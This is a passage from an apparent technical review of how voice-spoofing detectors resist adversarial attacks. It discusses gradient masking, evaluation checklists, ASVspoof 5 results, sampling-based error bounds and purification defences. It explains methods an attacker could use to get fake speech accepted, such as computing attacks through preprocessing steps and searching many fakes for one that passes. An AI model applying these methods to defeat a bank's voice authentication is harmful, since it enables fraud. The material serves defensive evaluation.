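The validation set should also contain spoofing methods absent from the training data. Across 48 training runs, Alavi found that using such methods to choose checkpoints selected around the second epoch, whereas the usual rule selected the seventh. On spoofing methods used in neither training nor checkpoint selection, the earlier checkpoints had EERs 9.9 points lower under attack and 5.4 points lower without one. For the detector trained on additive noise, the EER on unattacked speech fell from 14.8% to 7.4%. Some of the accuracy that seems to be lost through adversarial training may therefore be lost by training for too long. All of these recordings came from one corpus,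 ASVspoof 5, and the benefit may be smaller on others.

### The computing bill

Training on K-step attacks takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so FGSM takes about twice as much and ten-step PGD about eleven times as much. Methods that also train on the original recording need one more gradient computation. F-SAT uses two attack steps and trains on both the original and attacked versions of each recording, so it needs four gradient computations, which matches the fourfold increase in its training time.

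Alavi avoided most of this computation by updating the filters with gradients already computed for the detector's update. An epoch took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters and 4.4 for standard training. Ten-step PGD on the same detector would take about 48 minutes per epoch. Alavi's method is faster because the whole training set shares eight filters, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each recording.

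Whichever method the developer chooses, the trained detector is no slower at login.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

A gradient attack can fail because the detector is robust, or because gradient masking has made its gradients useless.

The detector with three weights shows how easily masking can arise. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, it gave a fake with measurements (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) a score of 0.7 and caught it. Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to a measurement doesn't change its rounded value, so every gradient is zero, PGD never alters the fake, and the detector appears perfectly robust in the test. Yet the altered fake from before, (0.05, 0.35, 0.15), is unchanged by the rounding, scores −0.175 and is accepted as genuine. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing gradients will find it.

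Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that had just appeared at a leading conference. Seven relied on gradients that were broken, random or numerically unusable, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two exceptions. Attacks on it succeeded about as often as its creators had reported, leaving the model 47% accurate on attacked photographs. This is encouraging for adversarial training in general, but Mądry and colleagues used many-step attacks with restarts, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a spoofing detector trained and tested with two-step attacks.

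### A checklist for the informed attacker

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs of masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) expands them into a long checklist. The table below adapts the parts that matter most for a spoofing detector.

| Test | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, several random starts, different step sizes | The error rises and then levels off; doubling the steps changes nothing | A single step does more damage than many |
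| Larger budgets | The error rises until every fake gets in | The error stops rising while some fakes are still caught |
| Attacks without gradients, including random noise and attacks that see only accept or reject | They do less damage than gradient attacks | They succeed where gradient attacks fail |
| Transfer from a similar detector | It does less damage than attacking the detector directly | It does more |
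| Attacks on the whole system, from the audio file to the decision | The attack still works with every processing step in place | It works only after someone removes one of the steps |

The test with larger budgets checks whether the attack works. An attacker with no limit could turn a fake into an exact copy of a genuine recording, which the detector has to accept, so an unlimited attack that fails must be faulty.

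A spoofing detector may resample the audio, trim silences, apply a codec and compute a spectrogram. If a step is random, the attacker has to average the gradients over many random draws. Wu and colleagues tested smoothing filters only against an attacker who didn't know about them. A median filter raised the undefended SENet's accuracy under attack from 48% to 82%, but that result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who includes it in the gradient computation.

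The developer should also count a fake as missed if any of the attacks gets it accepted. If two attacks each succeed on 10 of the same 100 fakes, their average success rate is 10%, but together they may get anywhere from 10 to 20 fakes accepted, depending on how many they have in common.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five warning signs don't cover every case of gradient masking, so a defence can show none of them and still mask its gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. A standard set of attacks that needs no tuning, like the one proposed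 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is therefore a sensible minimum, but a thorough evaluation also needs attacks designed for the particular defence.

White-box tests can also overstate the threat from the attackers a bank is likely to face. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for image detectors, evaluates adversarial training when the attacker's model and training data differ from the defender's. A developer should report results from both kinds of test, because robustness against outsiders can't be relied on once the detector's details leak.

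### What the speech studies tested

The next table applies the checklist to five studies of adversarially trained spoofing detectors. "No" means that the study reports no such test.

| Test | Wu and colleagues | Kawa and colleagues | GANBA | Zhang and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks recomputed on the retrained detector | Not stated | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| More steps than in training | No | No | No | 5 instead of 2 | 1,500, and 4,500 for two runs |
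| Several restarts | No | No | No | 2 | No |
| Larger budget than in training | No | No | No | No, smaller | Yes, almost unlimited |
| Attack without gradients | No | No | No | No | No |
| Transfer | No | From two other detectors | From a copy of the undefended system | From a second copy and another model | From the standard detector |
| Attack on the audio itself | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row matters most. Wu and colleagues report testing the retrained detectors on adversarial examples, but don't say whether they computed new ones. If they reused the examples made for the original detectors, the retrained SENet's 92.40% measures only its resistance to those, and it might do far worse against examples made for it.

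Kawa and colleagues' results contain one of the warning signs. Before adversarial training, FGSM attacks computed on the LCNN itself raised its EER to 71–81%, while those computed on SpecRNet raised it to only about 25%. After training, the SpecRNet attacks were more effective, giving an EER of 14.7–15.6%, compared with 9.9–11.4% for attacks computed on the LCNN. The EER without any attack was 8.8%, so the LCNN's own gradients had become nearly useless for a single-step attack, while perturbations computed on SpecRNet still worked.

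The masking was only partial, since ten-step PGD run directly on the LCNN did more damage (12.5–18.7%) than PGD transferred from SpecRNet (11.6–14.3%). But the weakest transferred FGSM attack did about as much damage as direct PGD of similar energy, even though the PGD attacker had access to the detector and took ten times as many steps. The 12.5% average that Kawa and colleagues report therefore probably understates the damage a determined white-box attacker could do. A test with 100 steps and several restarts would show by how much.

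Zhang and colleagues ran more of the tests, and the number of attack steps greatly affected the detector's accuracy. Against attacks on the 0–8 kHz range, the F-SAT detector's average accuracy was 86.7% with two steps and 66.6% with five. A second restart lowered it by only another 0.2 points. Restarts can't make up for too few steps, though, and there is no evidence in the results that five were enough.

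In their transfer results with five steps and two restarts, frequency attacks computed on a second copy of the model did about as much damage as attacks computed on the detector itself. This would normally suggest masking, but a mistake in labelling those rows seems more likely, because the same thing happened with the undefended RawNet3, and only in the rows with two restarts.

Alavi's study is the most careful of the five. For each of the twelve filter-trained versions of the detector, filters fitted to the standard detector were less effective than filters fitted to that version directly, as expected. But the attack was still getting stronger after 1,500 steps. When Alavi ran it for 4,500 steps on two of the training runs, the EER rose from 32.3% to 36.1% for the detector trained on adjusted filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% for the one trained on random filters. Both detectors were therefore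 weaker than the shorter attack had suggested, though their ranking didn't change.

Alavi also applied the attack filter to genuine speech, to check whether the detector had merely learned to reject anything filtered. The EERs were then 24.7% after training on adjusted filters and 25.5% after training on random ones. The EER of the detector trained on adjusted filters didn't rise, as it would have if the detector were rejecting all filtered speech. But its advantage shrank from eight points to 0.8, so the training seems to have made its scores change less when an attacker filters the fakes, without making it much better at telling filtered fakes from filtered genuine speech.

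None of the five studies included a gradient-free attack, which is the most direct check for gradient masking and the most realistic attack on a service that gives callers only an accept or reject decision.

### Evidence from speaker recognition

The closest thing to a full adaptive evaluation was done on speaker recognition models. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained AudioNet, a convolutional network, to identify which of 251 people was speaking. They trained one version normally and another on ten-step PGD attacks on the waveform, then attacked both in many ways. They saved each altered recording as a 16-bit audio file before testing it, because rounding can undo very small changes. The table gives percentage accuracy on 2,887 recordings.

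| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06 | 95.67 |
| FGSM | 19.61 | 75.20 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0 | 58.19 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0 | 53.83 |
| FAKEBOB (estimates gradients from scores) | 0.35 | 85.63 |
| SirenAttack (searches without gradients) | 0.38 | 86.73 |
| C&W, no limit on size | 0 | 0 |
| Kenansville (signal processing) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These attacks reveal no warning signs of false robustness in the adversarially trained model. Attacks with many steps do more damage than single-step attacks, and attacks without gradients do less than those with them. An unlimited attack always succeeds, though it needs a perturbation about 19 decibels louder than before adversarial training. The robustness is real, but the model now misidentifies 433 in 10,000 recordings of ordinary speech, up from 94.

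The ten-step result still overstated the model's robustness. After tuning the PGD step size on a sample of 1,000 recordings, Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy to 47.0%, 11 points below that result. The difference was larger for a version of the model that randomly merged similar input frames. Its accuracy was 85.5% under a 100-step attack that averaged over 50 random draws, but 60.6% after they tuned the step size and averaged over 275 draws. Both were adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and even the weaker one would have seemed an adequate test in a paper.

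Training on PGD gave no protection against Kenansville, which distorts the speech heavily instead of optimising a small perturbation. When Chen and colleagues added Kenansville to the training attacks, the model didn't become more resistant and its accuracy on ordinary speech fell considerably.

The lessons about testing should carry over to spoofing detectors because they concern the attacks more than the task. Ten attack steps are too few, the step size needs tuning, and a random component needs far more averaging than one might guess. Several of the spoofing studies stopped their attacks at or before a point where Chen and colleagues' numbers were still falling.

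The accuracies measured on AudioNet don't carry over to other tasks. An attack on AudioNet succeeded if the model named any of the 250 wrong speakers, whereas a spoofing detector has only two possible answers, and the attacker needs it to classify spoofed speech as genuine. AudioNet also recognised only people it had been trained on, while a bank's speaker verifier has to handle new customers. Chen and colleagues expected similar results for verification but didn't test adversarially trained models on it.

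Spoofing detection also relies on different cues from speaker recognition. A person's voice affects the whole recording, so a model can lose some of the evidence and still recognise the speaker. A good synthesiser leaves only faint traces, which a small perturbation may be enough to cover. If so, the same training would help a spoofing detector less than it helped AudioNet, and would reduce its accuracy on ordinary speech more.

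## Testing on attacks that were absent from training

More steps or better settings make an attack stronger but don't change its type. A real attacker may use a type that the detector was never trained on. Whether the detector still works depends on how the new attack differs from the attacks used in training.

### Three ways an attack can be new

An unseen attack can be a stronger version of a known one, such as one with a larger budget or a bigger pitch shift. The F-SAT detector, for example, did much worse when the attack took five steps instead of two.

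An attack can also alter the recording in a different way from the attacks used in training, for example by filtering it when the developer trained the detector on added noise. Resistance to one kind of alteration may or may not extend to another. Against filters, Alavi's noise-trained detector did worse than the standard detector on In-the-Wild but better on ASVspoof 5.

Finally, the fake can come from a synthesiser that was not in the training data. The attacker may then need no perturbation, because the fake may already lack the traces the detector relies on.

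When fake speech comes from a synthesiser and a filter that were both absent from training, the detector's error rate alone doesn't show which of them caused the errors. The developer has to test the same synthesiser's speech with and without the filter to find out.

### What a small perturbation budget leaves out

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would guarantee protection only against changes within the budget ε. Kawa and colleagues' smallest FGSM budget was 0.0005, on waveforms whose values run from −1 to 1. A loud moment in speech might reach 0.5, and turning the volume down by 1% would change that value by 0.005, ten times the budget, without anyone hearing the difference. A filter that halves the amplitude of some frequencies changes the waveform much more, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

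Speech from a new synthesiser is even further from the training recordings. If two four-second recordings each have a root-mean-square value of 0.1, each has an L2 norm of about 25, and if their waveforms are unrelated, they are about 36 apart. Two synthesisers reading the same sentence in the same voice would normally produce recordings about this far apart, because their waveforms don't line up sample by sample. Kawa and colleagues' smallest PGD budget, by comparison, was 0.1. A guarantee that holds only near one recording would therefore not cover the other.

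The detector may still do well on the new attack, since training on small perturbations might teach it cues that also survive a filter. The guarantee doesn't imply this, so it needs to be measured.

### How ASVspoof 5 introduced adversarial attacks

The largest shared test of this kind is ASVspoof 5, whose main evaluation set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, making it almost ten times the size of the 2019 set. In their 2024 overview, Wang and colleagues describe how the organisers and outside contributors built it from audiobooks that volunteers had recorded on their own equipment. One group of contributors made synthetic speech, which the organisers used to train stand-in detectors and a stand-in verifier. A second group built more synthesisers and voice converters, and tuned them by testing their fakes against the stand-ins. Some of these fakes then went through Malafide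 filters, which target the detector, or Malacopula filters, which target the verifier, or both.

The training set contains attacks A01 to A08, the development set A09 to A16, and the evaluation set A17 to A32. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks are adversarial, while the training and development sets contain no adversarial attacks. The adversarial filters were therefore new to any model trained only on the supplied data.

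Although the evaluation attacks have new numbers, eight of the 16 reuse a development system in some form. A20 and A23, for example, are filtered versions of two development attacks. Entrants limited to the supplied data could use the development set only for validation, but validation affects which version of a detector they keep.

The challenge organizers also finalized their filters before testing the entrants' detectors and did not refit the filters to individual entries, so the adversarial attacks are transfer attacks.

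### Results with and without the filters

In their January 2026 evaluation of the results, Wang and colleagues measure the filters' effect with a detection cost instead of an EER. The detection cost is the share of fakes accepted plus 1.9 times the share of genuine recordings rejected, at the threshold that minimizes this sum. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that accepts everything scores 1.

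Among the better half of the entries that used only the supplied data, adding a Malafide filter to attack A17 raised the detection cost substantially. Malacopula had a smaller effect, as expected of a filter aimed at the verifier, and the winning entry even did better on two attacks that used it. When entrants had to combine a detector with a verifier, however, Malacopula raised the median detection cost by more than 0.1, which is a good reason to test the two together.

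Entrants who could use outside data and pretrained speech models had much lower detection costs on all attacks. The gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks also shrank greatly, though adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect.

Two later results are consistent with the filters making attacks harder to detect. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) lists six of the seven adversarial attacks among the hardest for its combined verifier and detector. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) found A19 and the filtered A20 hardest for an entry with an EER of 20.45%. But both of those attacks join snippets of recorded speech, an old method of synthesis, so A20 may have been hard mainly because of its synthesiser. The evaluation set has no unfiltered version of A20 for comparison.

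An unfiltered synthesiser can also be harder to detect than one with an adversarial filter. For entries that used outside data, the hardest attack was A28, an unfiltered, freely available version of YourTTS. Its detection cost of 0.33 implies an EER of at least 11%, because the cost at the EER threshold is 2.9 times the EER. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 7.74% on A28, 4.97% on A31, which has a Malacopula filter, and 0.76% on A17, which is unfiltered.

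Alavi's Malafide attack on ASVspoof 5 recordings is still the best source for comparing EERs. The EER was 10.5% without the filter and 47.4% with it. The attacker had the detector, so this result is better evidence of what a determined attacker can do than the challenge results are.

### The leading entrants did not report adversarial training

The two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had EERs of 36.04% and 29.12%. The table shows the three best entries in each condition and how each team altered its training data. The organisers identify the entries only by number.

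| Entry | Outside data | EER (%) | Alterations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | No | 8.61 | Pre-emphasis, masking parts of the spectrogram, low-pass filtering |
| T47 | No | 9.18 | Noise, codecs, RawBoost, vocoded speech, speed changes |
| T24 | No | 10.43 | Noise, codecs, reverberation, pitch and speed changes |
| T45 | Yes | 2.59 | Vocoded and synthetic speech, codecs, noise, reverberation |
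| T36 | Yes | 3.41 | RawBoost, noise, high-pass and low-pass filtering |
| T27 | Yes | 3.42 | Noise, codecs, reverberation |

Wang and colleagues list no adversarial training for these six or for the other leading entries in their summary. Several teams did use random filters, either directly or through RawBoost, a tool that applies random filtering and noise to the waveform. Their detectors were therefore trained on some filtered speech, but not on speech filtered to fool a detector.

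A later detector did about as well as T45 with a single model instead of an ensemble. In *RAT*, Staněk, Firc and colleagues (2026) reached an EER of 2.57% by giving the model a genuine recording of the same speaker alongside each training example. They also used random noise, filters and RawBoost, but no adversarial training. The comparison with T45 isn't quite fair, though, because their pretrained encoder would not have qualified for the challenge.

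A good detector can thus withstand many transferred filters without adversarial training. None of the leading teams reported trying adversarial training, so it is unknown whether it would have lowered these error rates further.

An EER does not measure how well a system works at a threshold fixed in advance. T45 had the winning EER, but its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the organisers' preset threshold, so it would have accepted every fake at that threshold. Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the scores, without changing the model.

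### Old attacks can be new to a detector

Whether an attack is new to a detector depends much more on the detector's training data than on the attack's age. Wang and colleagues invited the five best teams that had used outside data to run their detectors on older collections, and four agreed. Their EERs were 3.3–4.3% on a sample of ASVspoof 5, 6.9–14.7% on In-the-Wild and 16.3–26.6% on the ASVspoof 2019 data. AASIST, which was trained on data from ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of about 1% there.

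In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 for their company's detector, and quote 0.38–0.79% for four commercial rivals. Their detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from every attack except YourTTS, including all the attacks that used adversarial filters. YourTTS accounted for 146 of the 302 fakes it missed.

These detectors have improved a lot since the challenge. But YourTTS and several of the other synthesisers are public tools, and a company could well have trained its detector on their output by 2026, so the test may no longer contain any attacks new to that detector. Selvarajan and colleagues also point out that this type of benchmark doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

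### Bounding the chance of error by sampling

A test set gives an error rate only for the recordings it contains. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (March 2026), calculated an upper bound on the chance that a detector accepts a random fake from a given synthesiser. The method needs only the detector's output, the probability Z that a recording is genuine. The detector accepts the recording if Z is above 1/2.

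1. Generate many fakes, drawing the texts and any other settings at random, and record Z for each.
2. Convert each Z into a penalty, e^(t(Z − 1/2)), where t is a positive number. The penalty is above 1 for every accepted fake and above 0 for every rejected one, so the true average penalty can't be lower than the true share of fakes accepted.
3. Split the penalties into k batches of n, average each batch, take the largest average and divide it by a safety factor δ, which is less than 1. The result is the bound.
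4. Calculate the chance that the bound is too low. This requires every batch average to fall below δ times the true average, and the probability of that is at most (1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)² / c²))^k, where c is the standard deviation of the penalties divided by their mean.

Suppose a detector gives 99% of a synthesiser's fakes a Z of 0.05 and the other 1% a Z of 0.95. The best choice of t is about 5.1, which makes the average penalty 0.199. With δ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.22, although the detector accepts only 1% of the fakes. With 40 batches of 500, the chance that the bound is too low is at most about 1 in 1,800. The bound can therefore be reliable but very loose. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a high bound may mean either a weak detector or a cautious estimate.

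They also applied the method to ordinary alterations of 300 recordings, using their own wav2vec 2.0 detector with an AASIST back end. Several of the alterations were stronger versions of ones used in training. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which the bound on the chance of error was below 1%.

| Alteration | Range in training | Range in the test | Recordings with a bound below 1% |
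|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter (cutoff) | 3.4–7.5 kHz | 2.5–3 kHz | 99 |
| High-pass filter (cutoff) | 100–400 Hz | 500–1,000 Hz | 87 |
| Change of speed (factor) | 0.8–1.25 | 0.75–1.35 | 84 |
| Pitch shift (semitones) | up to 4 | up to 6 | 61 |

Resistance to mild low-pass filtering carried over well to stronger filtering, but resistance to small pitch shifts carried over much less well to larger ones. Training on an alteration wasn't enough either. With band-pass filters drawn from the same wide range as in training, under 1% of recordings had such a bound, compared with 95% for a narrower range, so whether the same detector looks robust can depend on the range chosen.

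### Fine-tuning on a tenth of a synthesiser's output

Kushnir and colleagues then tested six speech synthesisers. For each one, they fine-tuned the detector on 10% of the generated speech and recalculated the bound on the other 90%. The last column gives the chance, from step 4, that the new bound is too low.

| Synthesiser | Bound before | Bound after | Chance that the new bound is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
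| Vosk | 0.135 | 0.069 | 8 in 10 million |
| Silero | 0.503 | 0.058 | 2 in 100,000 |
| CosyVoice | 0.524 | 0.266 | 3 in 10,000 |
| F5-TTS | 0.402 | 0.232 | negligible |
| ElevenLabs | 0.331 | 0.200 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Finevoice | 0.145 | 0.072 | 2 in 100,000 |

Silero's bound fell almost ninefold, while the others fell about twofold or less. The experiment doesn't show why, but CosyVoice's speech may be more varied than Silero's or leave fainter traces, so the detector learns less from a small sample. The remaining difference between the two bounds is larger than it looks, because the calculation for Silero used a more cautious safety factor (0.5, versus 0.9 for CosyVoice).

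The guarantees are also weaker than the stated confidence level, which allows a one-in-a-million chance that a bound is wrong. After fine-tuning, only F5-TTS meets that level. One likely reason is that errors had become rarer, so the average penalty depended on fewer fakes and was harder to estimate. The formula also assumes that t is fixed in advance, but the published algorithm picks the t that gives the lowest bound on the same samples. I'd hesitate to call the bounds certificates, but they are still useful evidence of improvement.

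Fine-tuning trains the detector on the new synthesiser's speech, so the experiment shows how quickly a developer can adapt a detector once he has samples. It doesn't test whether training on one synthesiser helps the detector recognise speech from the next. Kushnir and colleagues also don't report whether the fine-tuned detectors rejected genuine speech more often.

### An average is no protection against a search

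The bound applies to fakes drawn at random from a chosen distribution of texts and settings, but an attacker can choose which fakes to submit. If the detector accepts 1% of a synthesiser's fakes, an attacker who generates 100 has a 63% chance that it will accept at least one. With a copy of the detector, he can find that fake and submit only that one. He can improve his chances further by using the detector's gradients to add a perturbation that the synthesiser would practically never produce by chance.

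The sampling method bounds an average over a broad family of recordings, while the min-max objective addresses the worst case within a tiny neighbourhood of each recording. Neither method bounds the worst case over the broad family, which is what a bank would want.

### More synthesisers or more recordings

If new synthesisers are the main worry, detectors can be trained on more of them. Yi, Xue and colleagues (*Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*, 2026) tested whether the variety of training data matters more than its size. They took 1,000 fakes from each of 53 generation methods in four datasets, added 10,000 genuine recordings from one of the four, and trained a wav2vec 2.0 detector with an AASIST back end. They compared it with the same model trained on each dataset in full. The table gives EERs in per cent on three collections that were not used to train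 any of the detectors.

| Training set | Hours | Generation methods | In-the-Wild | VoiceWukong | FSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 94 | 53 | 2.06 | 19.46 | 17.58 |
| CD-ADD | 278 | 5 | 9.83 | 25.20 | 29.91 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 604 | 8 | 17.20 | 32.52 | 34.05 |
| SpeechFake (Chinese and English) | 859 | 30 | 2.63 | 26.28 | 23.64 |
| SpoofCeleb | 1,982 | 10 | 3.57 | 23.58 | 31.85 |

The mixed set, which was the smallest and had the most methods, gave the lowest error on all three tests. SpeechFake had the second most methods and the second-lowest average error. However, part of the mixed set's advantage may come from its small size. In a separate experiment, Yi and colleagues found that a detector trained on a fifth of SpeechFake mostly did better on other datasets than one trained on all of it, so the full sets are a weak baseline. The mixed set also draws its fakes from four datasets,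 which adds variety in speakers and recording conditions. A comparison with 63,000 recordings from SpeechFake alone would have been more informative.

More training data doesn't always help, even when it comes from other datasets. Wang and colleagues trained another wav2vec 2.0 detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 datasets. Adding the 2015 data to the ASVspoof 5 training data lowered the pooled EER from 15.2% to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1%. On Codecfake, a collection of speech made with neural codecs, the EER stayed above 21% with every combination.

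### Accidental cues survive in larger datasets

Combining datasets may not help if they share the same accidental cue. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* tested reliance on pauses by adding four seconds of silence before each fake in the 2019 evaluation set. Silence contains no signs of synthesis, so adding it should barely affect a detector that judges only the speech. The table gives detection costs, where lower is better. I calculated the last column from the published relative increases, so its values are approximate.

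| Training data | Alterations in training | Cost, unaltered | Cost, silence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RawBoost | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | RawBoost | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 2019 | Wider mix, including trimmed pauses | 0.203 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | Wider mix, including trimmed pauses | 0.261 | 0.20 |

With RawBoost alone, silence multiplied the cost by about 65 for the detector trained on the 2019 data and by about 17 for the one trained on both datasets. The extra data therefore reduced the reliance on pauses but did not eliminate it, probably because pauses also differ between genuine and fake speech in the ASVspoof 5 training set.

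Trimming pauses in training removed an accidental cue and made the detectors much less sensitive to added silence. Even with the silence added, though, they had higher detection costs than detectors trained on the same data with RawBoost alone. The augmentation mix that included trimming also included noise, reverberation and codecs, so trimming may not have caused the higher costs.

This also makes the ASVspoof 5 results harder to interpret. The organisers removed the silence at the start and end of the evaluation recordings but not the training recordings, so a detector that had learned to use those pauses would do badly in the evaluation even on speech from a synthesiser in its training data.

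Adversarial training with small perturbations is poorly suited to removing this cue, because the perturbations can add faint noise to a pause but can't change its length.

### Which helps more against new attacks

The evidence suggests that broader training data helps more than adversarial training against new synthesisers. Yi and colleagues found that broader data lowered error rates on three unfamiliar collections. F-SAT barely improved accuracy on unattacked speech from unfamiliar sources, and Alavi's filter training slightly increased errors on unattacked In-the-Wild recordings.

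Adversarial training has the better evidence for resisting alterations optimised against the detector, provided the developer trained on the right kind of alteration. Training on adjusted filters made Alavi's detector more resistant to a filter attack on average, while Yi and colleagues tested no such attacks. The benefit is less clear when the attacker has to optimise the alterations on another model, as Kawa and colleagues' results suggest, since they found small gains against transferred attacks. The benefit may also depend on how the developer picks the final checkpoint, because with a better selection rule Alavi's standard detector was about as resistant as the filter-trained one.

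These results come from different detectors and tests, so they can't show whether the benefits of the two approaches add together or interfere with each other. A direct comparison would need four versions of one detector, trained on few or many synthesisers, each with and without adversarial training. The developer would test all four on whole families of synthesisers excluded from training, then fit new filters and perturbations to each version separately. In every training set, the genuine and fake speech should come from the same sources. In Yi and colleagues' mixed set, 23,000 of the 53,000 fakes came from datasets that supplied no genuine speech, so a detector could have identified those fakes by recognising the dataset.

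## Combining the trained detector with other defences

Neither adversarial training nor broader data covers every attack, so a bank may want to add other defences to the trained detector. Some clean the incoming audio or check it for tampering, and the bank can add them to its existing detector. Others require the caller to provide more than a voice.

### Smoothing the spectrogram

A smoothing filter replaces each value in the spectrogram with a summary of the values around it. A mean filter uses their average, a median filter uses the middle value, and a Gaussian filter gives nearer values more weight. When a perturbation raises some values and lowers their neighbours, the changes partly cancel out. The filter needs no training and very little computation.

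Wu and colleagues applied all three filters to attacked spectra, before and after adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 2019 development set.

| Filter | SENet, ordinary training | SENet, adversarial training | VGG-like, ordinary training | VGG-like, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.32 | 92.40 | 37.06 | 98.60 |
| Median | 82.00 | 93.74 | 92.72 | 98.96 |
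| Mean | 82.39 | 93.76 | 93.95 | 99.24 |
| Gaussian | 78.93 | 83.72 | 84.39 | 87.22 |

Adversarial training lowered error rates more than any filter did alone. Adding a mean filter to it cut the VGG-like detector's error rate from 1.40% to 0.76%, and the SENet's from 7.60% to 6.24%.

The Gaussian filter made both adversarially trained detectors worse. All four accuracies with the filter are below the 89.7% that a detector would get by labelling every recording a spoof, and adversarial training raised them by less than five percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the blurring itself caused most of the errors, since neither detector had trained on blurred spectra. Wu and colleagues don't report how any filter affects unattacked speech, so the effect on customers is unknown.

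The attacker in these tests didn't know about the filter. Suppose a mean filter averages nine neighbouring values, and an attack with a budget of 5 raises five of them by 5 and lowers the other four by 5. The average changes by only 5/9, or about 0.6. An attacker who knows about the filter can raise all nine values by 5, which changes the average by the full 5. The filter still prevents the attacker from using fine patterns, which may weaken the attack, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

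### Removing frequencies and faint sounds

Nguyen-Vu, Doan and colleagues (2023) cleaned the audio itself in *On the Defense of Spoofing Countermeasures Against Adversarial Attacks*. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *advdefensecm*, they tried two methods against FGSM and PGD attacks, using code for the LCNN and SENet models from Liu and colleagues' 2019 attacks. A band-pass filter keeps only a middle range of frequencies, while VisuShrink splits a recording into wavelets (short waves of different lengths and positions) and deletes the weak ones.

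VisuShrink's usual threshold is σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the estimated noise level and n is the number of samples. For a four-second recording with 64,000 samples, that is about 4.7σ. Pure noise rarely exceeds this threshold, so the method removes nearly all of it. Faint traces of synthesis may also fall below the threshold, in which case the method removes evidence the detector could use along with the perturbation.

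The project description mentions no adversarially trained detector and no attack computed through either step. In a later study, described below, an attack computed through a band-pass filter removed much of the filter's benefit. The filter probably also helps less on a traditional telephone line, which already removes the highest and lowest frequencies.

### Adding random noise at login

A perturbation depends on a precise pattern of small changes, and random noise can disrupt that pattern. The simplest version adds noise once and scores the result. Randomised smoothing scores many noisy copies and combines the results, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the detector labels noisy copies of a fake "spoof" with probability p, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

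σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority verdict. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

The guarantee requires a lot of noise. With p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the noise needs σ = 0.43 to cover perturbations with an L2 norm up to 1. Speech with a root-mean-square value of 0.1 would be less than a quarter as strong as that noise. Even for Kawa and colleagues' smallest PGD budget of 0.1, the noise would be almost half as strong as the speech.

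*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) tested noise addition, which Kim and colleagues had proposed for audio deepfake detectors in 2025. On unattacked speech, noise raised AASIST's EER from 1.17% to 9.83%, and that of another waveform detector, Res-TSSDNet, from 2.17% to 24.42%. Randomised smoothing did similar harm. On a third detector, RawGAT-ST, noise did almost no harm on unattacked speech, but it raised the EER under the C&W attack from 20.70% to 37.92%. Kayhan and Yan attribute such failures to the noise damaging the detector's cues more than it damages the perturbation.

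These detectors had fixed parameters. A detector trained on speech with the same noise would probably lose less accuracy, and a developer who is retraining anyway could add the noise to the training data.

### Purifying suspicious recordings with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise step by step. To purify a recording, the defence first adds enough noise to drown out a small perturbation, then uses the network to reconstruct clean speech:

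x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise

Here x is the spectrogram, t sets the strength, and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. If a_t is 0.81, for example, the spectrogram keeps 90% of its size and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.44. The perturbation also keeps 90% of its size, so most of the removal happens in the reconstruction, which is unlikely to restore a pattern hidden by the noise.

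Reconstruction has a longer history in this field. *Defense for Black-box Attacks on Anti-spoofing Models by Self-Supervised Learning* used Mockingjay, which was trained to fill in recordings with 15% of the audio masked, according to Khan and colleagues. Any such method can also erase the traces of synthesis, which spoofing detection depends on but speech recognition does not.

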